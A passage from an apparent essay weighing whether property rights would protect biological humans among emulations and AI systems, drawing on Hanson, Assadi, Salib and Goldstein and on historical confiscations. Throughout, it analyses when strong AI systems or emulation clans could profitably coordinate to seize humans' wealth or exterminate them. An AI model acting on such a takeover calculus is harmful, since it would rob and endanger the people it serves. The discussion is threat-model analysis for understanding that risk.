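which means that p must be smaller than v. Americans own more than $150 trillion, so Alaska's share is below 1%, and even a one in a hundred chance of being next would make the seizure a bad bargain.

Biological humans would be a much more tempting target in the early days of emulations. Hanson says they would start out owning everything from which the new economy grows. If they still owned 60% when emulations became strong enough to take it, each emulation could become two and a half times as rich. An emulation would gain on average even if she thought it more likely than not that her own wealth would be seized next. If taking the humans' property also destroyed half of all wealth, she would still gain on average as long as that chance was below 20%. The careful investors whom Hanson expects to win would be more reluctant than these averages suggest.

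### Assadi's exceptions

Assadi accepts that the fear wouldn't restrain a single agent that needed nobody else. An AI system might reach that position if AI research sped itself up explosively, which he gives a 5–10% chance. The danger is smaller at the start with emulations, because the first ones would be many separate people. But a superorganism that had outgrown every rival would be in the same position as the lone AI system.

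Property rules also matter less to strong parties who can coordinate almost perfectly, since they could rob the weak without turning on each other. Assadi doubts that AI systems will coordinate that well. Even fully rational parties hide information from each other and have trouble committing to future actions, and he doesn't expect shared source code to solve this, because neural networks are as hard to read as brains. Copies of one person would have fewer secrets from each other, but two clans would have roughly the same problems as two human families. The risk that the strong will coordinate to rob the weak is more worrying if a handful of clans hold most of the power.

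His other exception is a sharp division between insiders and outsiders. If the victims are visibly different from everybody else, the robbers can treat the theft as a special case. Grace had the same worry, and thought a mixture of many kinds of robots and part-human minds would make people safer. Assadi replies that most natural divisions between groups don't lead to wars of extermination. He thinks denying rights to AI systems would itself create such a division, and cites the killing of the French in Haiti in 1804, after a successful slave revolt.

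In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson recommends that humans and any strange new neighbors live among each other and settle disputes through the same institutions, with as few formal legal differences as possible. This would be difficult for emulations and biological humans, because the emulations' cities would probably be too hot and crowded for humans, and most emulations would think too fast to have an ordinary conversation with them.

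The argument does carry over well to emulations in one respect. Assadi thinks it matters greatly whether the strong and the weak started out under the same property law. Amazon is organized in ways that a man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand, but it doesn't take his ice cream. The first emulations would remember owning houses and signing contracts, so they would know human law from experience, whether or not it protected them. Assadi's claim that paying wages would encourage companies to build trustworthy AI systems applies only loosely, since investors in emulations would look for a suitable person to copy instead of training a system.

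### Whether the strong could cut out only the useless

In AXRP's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the host, Daniel Filan, suggests that the strong could take property only from those who produce nothing. This would not frighten anyone the strong need, because workers would know they were safe for as long as they were useful.

Assadi answers that most workers don't expect to stay useful forever. A weak type of AI system might still have a job after human labor has become worthless, but better systems will probably make it obsolete too. It will then be an idle owner living on its savings, as the humans were, so it would be foolish to help establish a rule that idle owners lose everything. Filan grants that progress will probably continue long enough for this to matter, though he can imagine a final type that nothing replaces.

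Most emulations would have a similar reason for caution, since their minds would age and their trades might disappear. But a short-lived copy never retires, and a clan that keeps restarting its workers from a saved state may never have many idle members. Such a clan would fear obsolescence only if rivals might overtake the whole clan. Assadi suggests that humans could avoid uselessness by upgrading themselves, but the obvious upgrade is to become an emulation, which would help little if a thousand clans already filled nearly all the jobs.

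Filan also asks about a strong group that is sure it will never be obsolete and does 60% of the work, while weaker types do the other 40%. Assadi thinks that robbing the humans might still be a mistake, because the weaker workers would become afraid and strike or demand higher pay. Filan replies that the strong could kill them as well and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. By contrast, the other states couldn't produce more Texans by capturing Alaska. Assadi answers that computers are much easier to destroy than land, so workers who expected an attack could threaten to wreck theirs. Biological humans who owned shares in emulations' companies couldn't make that threat, because someone could rob them just by changing a register of shareholders.

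One reckless group might be enough to start a wave of robberies. Filan imagines that each strong party has a 0.5% chance of seizing property, and that one seizure makes others more likely. At that rate, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent clans tries is over 99%. Weak owners would then be safe only if the other clans reliably punished the first attempt. Assadi thinks AI systems might do this to protect the whole system, but they would need to believe that enough others would join them.

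Caplan expects the danger to grow with time. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he argues that emulations with human psychology would develop a separate identity and social network within a few of their own generations. They would then face a much smaller group that held most of the wealth and contributed nothing, which he thinks could lead to genocide. Hanson replied on Econlib that the retiree comparison offers "a reasonable hope" but no guarantee. He also admits that he can say little about what would follow the age of emulations, which he expects to last a year or two.

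In a review of Hanson's book, the sociologist Steve Fuller compared how emulations would likely treat humans to how humans treat other primates. Hanson replied that workers and retired people share financial, legal and political institutions. But he conceded that after enough change, emulations might see biological humans somewhat as people now see animals, even if the two could still talk. Assadi borrows a different answer from Grace, who argued that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. Filan objects that animals show clearly enough that they don't want to die, and humans kill them anyway. Assadi says that animals don't spare each other either, and that most meat-eaters have never considered that a stronger species might treat humans the same way.

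In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein rely on trade instead of fear to keep the peace. They model humans and AI systems with conflicting goals as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by attacking first. A treaty not to attack wouldn't help, because a successful attack would leave nobody to sue for the breach. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits, so that both sides could make many small bargains. Over time, the gains from these bargains would be worth more than a victory.

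Salib and Goldstein's argument covers people only while they have something to sell that the strong can't simply take. They think human work will keep some value for longer than many expect, but emulations would be close substitutes for human workers and run much faster. An outdated clan might keep a few slow, cheap jobs. Biological humans who lived entirely on dividends would be protected only by emulations' fear of being expropriated next and by whatever affection emulations still felt for them.

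### When a government takes property from everyone

Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, a policy the Bolsheviks began in Russia in 1918. They nationalized industry without compensation, seized peasants' produce and tried to abolish private trade. In the AXRP interview, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. Lenin abandoned the policy in 1921.

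The policy wasn't solely to blame, because a civil war was also cutting cities off from food and fuel. In *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, the economic historians Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison (2011) reconstructed Russia's national income from 1913 to 1928. They conclude that the two wars caused the country's deepest economic trauma of the century, and that the milder policy after 1921 hadn't fully repaired the damage by 1928.

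Even if the seizures did most of the damage, they are weak evidence about biological humans living among emulations. The Bolsheviks took grain from the people who grew it, and the growers responded by planting less, but idle owners have no production to cut. The important question for idle owners is whether other people stop working and investing when they see a seizure. Governments that robbed one conspicuous group provide better evidence on that.

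### When a government takes property from one group

The English monasteries of the 1530s were perhaps the closest historical parallel to wealthy humans among emulations. They lived largely on rents, had no army, and were easy to tell apart from other landowners. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII's government closed them and took their estates, paying pensions to many of the monks. A large revolt in the north failed to stop the closures. The Crown then sold much of the land to private buyers, who had strong reasons to defend the new distribution.

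The seizure doesn't seem to have frightened other owners into idleness. In *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*, Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer (2021) found that parishes where monasteries had drawn more income later had more textile mills, more holders of agricultural patents and a larger share of people working outside farming. The Crown did go on to take the chantries, religious endowments that paid priests to say masses for the dead, but a wool merchant had little reason to fear that his property would be next.

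Medieval kings took property from Jews in a similar way. In 1290 Edward I expelled the two or three thousand Jews in England and kept their houses and the debts that Christians owed them. Repeated taxes had already ruined many of them. Parliament granted Edward a tax that year, partly in return for the expulsion, and it raised roughly £116,000, much more than the property he took was worth. Many landowners owed money to Jewish lenders, so they had more reason to welcome the expulsion than to fear it.

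Events in France fit Assadi's argument better. Philip IV expelled the Jews and seized their property in 1306, arrested the Knights Templar the following year, and moved against Italian lenders in 1311. In *Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State* (1986), the economist John Veitch argues that kings could rob one group of financiers when another was ready to replace it. The Templars had reason to worry in 1306, but most French landowners were not financiers and could see these groups lose their property without expecting to lose their own.

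The expulsions probably harmed the economy, but slowly. Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama (2017), in *Jewish Communities and City Growth in Preindustrial Europe*, found that between 1400 and 1850 cities with Jewish communities grew about 30% faster than comparable cities without them. A king who needed money for a war that summer wouldn't have cared about losses that became visible after his death. Emulations who lived for centuries and expected to retire on investments would suffer more of the long-term losses themselves, which should make them somewhat more cautious.

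Nazi Germany shows that a minority can lose its rights inside a modern legal system. Jews made up less than 1% of the population and had been equal citizens since 1871. The government removed their citizenship in 1935 and forced them to sell their businesses cheaply, often to competitors, which it called "Aryanization". After the pogrom of November 1938, it fined them a billion Reichsmarks. Officials did much of this through decrees, registers and tax forms.

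Other German owners mostly kept their property and continued to invest. Christoph Buchheim and Jonas Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, argue that industrial firms still had considerable freedom to choose their contracts and investments. But Kilian Huber, Volker Lindenthal and Fabian Waldinger (2021), in *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance*, found that firms that lost Jewish managers to the persecution had persistently lower share prices, dividends and returns on assets. They estimate the total loss in market value at about 1.8% of Germany's national product. That is a large loss from removing a small number of people, but it was far smaller than Russia's collapse and didn't stop the government.

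Assadi draws a different lesson from the period, citing Martin Niemöller, the pastor famous for the lines that begin with the Nazis coming for others. Niemöller supported Hitler at first, but turned against the regime when it began to persecute Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. The Nazis did extend their persecution to more groups, and eventually to much of Europe. But this threat didn't unite German property owners in time, so Assadi's argument may describe what prudent owners should fear more accurately than what owners actually fear.

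In Uganda a similar seizure did ruin the economy. In August 1972 Idi Amin gave the country's Asians, who ran most of its trade, 90 days to leave. Soldiers and other regime supporters took over many of their shops and factories. Within months Amin also seized British-owned firms and tea estates. By one set of figures, manufacturing output fell by about two thirds between 1972 and 1979. A later government invited the Asians back and returned much of their property.

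Uganda's Asians, like Germany's Jews, were a small and conspicuous minority, so a clear line between victims and others doesn't by itself protect the economy. Germany had many other experienced managers and shopkeepers, while Uganda had few people who could take over from the Asians at short notice. German courts also kept enforcing contracts between owners the regime favored. Amin's soldiers robbed and killed Africans too, so nobody had much reason to invest. It's hard to separate the effects of the expulsion from those of the general lawlessness.

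If these cases are a guide, robbing idle owners would do the robbers little harm, because the owners do no work that would need replacing. Biological humans would be in a position like that of England's monks. The fear of being next protected people best when the government robbed indiscriminately, and worst when the victims were easy to distinguish and replace. This is roughly what we would expect from Filan's objection.

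A democracy with strong courts can also fail to protect one group's property. In 1942 the American government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, into camps. Many had to sell farms and shops within days for a fraction of their value, while other Americans' property remained secure. The Supreme Court upheld the policy. Alaska is safe partly because the rest of the country doesn't think of Alaskans as foreign.

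### Conquest without a shared law

Assadi argues that even conquerors seldom take everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule, and the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles. He also tells how the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded the Mongols to spare the Chinese because taxing them would pay better than killing them and turning their fields into pasture.

These conquerors had a use for the people they spared. Peasants grew the grain that was taxed, and a local prince could keep a province from rebelling. This is good evidence for Salib and Goldstein's view that people are safer when others gain from their work, but it shows little about what happens to owners with nothing to offer.

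British colonists took everything from the Aboriginal Tasmanians, whose island had been cut off by rising seas about 12,000 years earlier and who had very simple technology when the British arrived around 1800. Settlers took their hunting grounds and killed many of them, and the government moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died of disease. Assadi considers this the most plausible case of a total seizure that benefited the conquerors, and says negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. But the historian Henry Reynolds argues in *Fate of a Free People* (1995) that Aboriginal leaders stopped fighting in return for promises that the colonial government then broke. If Reynolds is right, the Tasmanians were able to make an agreement but had no way to enforce it.

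Assadi regards the removal of the Cherokees from Georgia as irrational. Thomas Jefferson had wanted Native Americans to adopt intensive farming, so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and could give up the rest. The Cherokees did adopt it, along with a written constitution, but Andrew Jackson's government drove them west anyway. Assadi thinks the removal taught other tribes not to trust American promises, and made later wars longer and more expensive. The war to remove the Seminoles from Florida, for example, lasted seven years and killed about 1,500 American soldiers.

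Many Georgians gained from the seizure, however. In 1832, before the Cherokees had left, the state gave away their land by lottery. Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie report in *Shocking Behavior* (2016) that nearly every adult white man in Georgia entered, and winners received land worth close to the median family's wealth. The winners' sons ended up no richer than the losers' sons. But a voter deciding whether to support the seizure could win land in the lottery and had very little reason to fear that Georgia would one day take his own farm.

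The Cherokees were partly inside the American legal system. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but the state ignored the decision and President Jackson didn't enforce it. Sharing a legal system with a stronger group helps weak owners only if someone powerful is willing to act on the court's judgment.

Even Jefferson's milder plan would have taken about nine tenths of the Cherokees' land. Assadi thinks the plan made economic sense, though he doesn't claim it was just. He tells Filan that he still expects wars and partial seizures in a future economy of AI systems. The fear of being next may therefore protect weak owners from extermination but leave them exposed to forced sales and special taxes. Bostrom's worry that the powerful will buy the laws they want would also remain.

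### Whether copy clans would be easy targets

Brain scans would show which clan each emulation belonged to, so a law that took the property of every copy of one person would have no unclear cases. Clan membership would therefore be clearer than membership in any human minority has ever been.

Being numerous should also help such groups. If a government seized one clan's property, the members of every other clan would know that they were just as easy to single out. The other clans would also have little to gain. If a thousand clans had equal wealth, robbing one would make the others 0.1% richer, and they would lose overall if the disruption reduced total wealth by more than that.

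Other divisions would be more dangerous because they occur only once. Biological humans differ from all emulations in the same obvious way, so a law against them could never apply to an emulation. Hanson also expects the thousand most successful clans to know each other well and to discriminate against less common ones. If those clans agreed to rob only the rare ones, each could feel fairly safe from the others. An old clan whose skills nobody needed could suffer the same fate as the monasteries, unless successful clans expected to grow old themselves.

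Mixed ownership would make it harder for a government to seize a clan's wealth. If the clan held small shares in thousands of firms that its rivals also partly owned, confiscating those shares would disrupt all of the firms. Teams that combined several clans would also make seizure harder, because many emulations would have a friend among the victims.

Property records would make confiscation easier. From the 1190s, English Jews had to keep copies of their loan agreements in official chests. These copies helped lenders prove their claims, but later showed the Crown what it could take. Clans would face the same dilemma, because to hold a whole clan liable for one copy's fraud, lenders would need a reliable list of its members and their property, and a hostile government could use the same list to take everything they owned.
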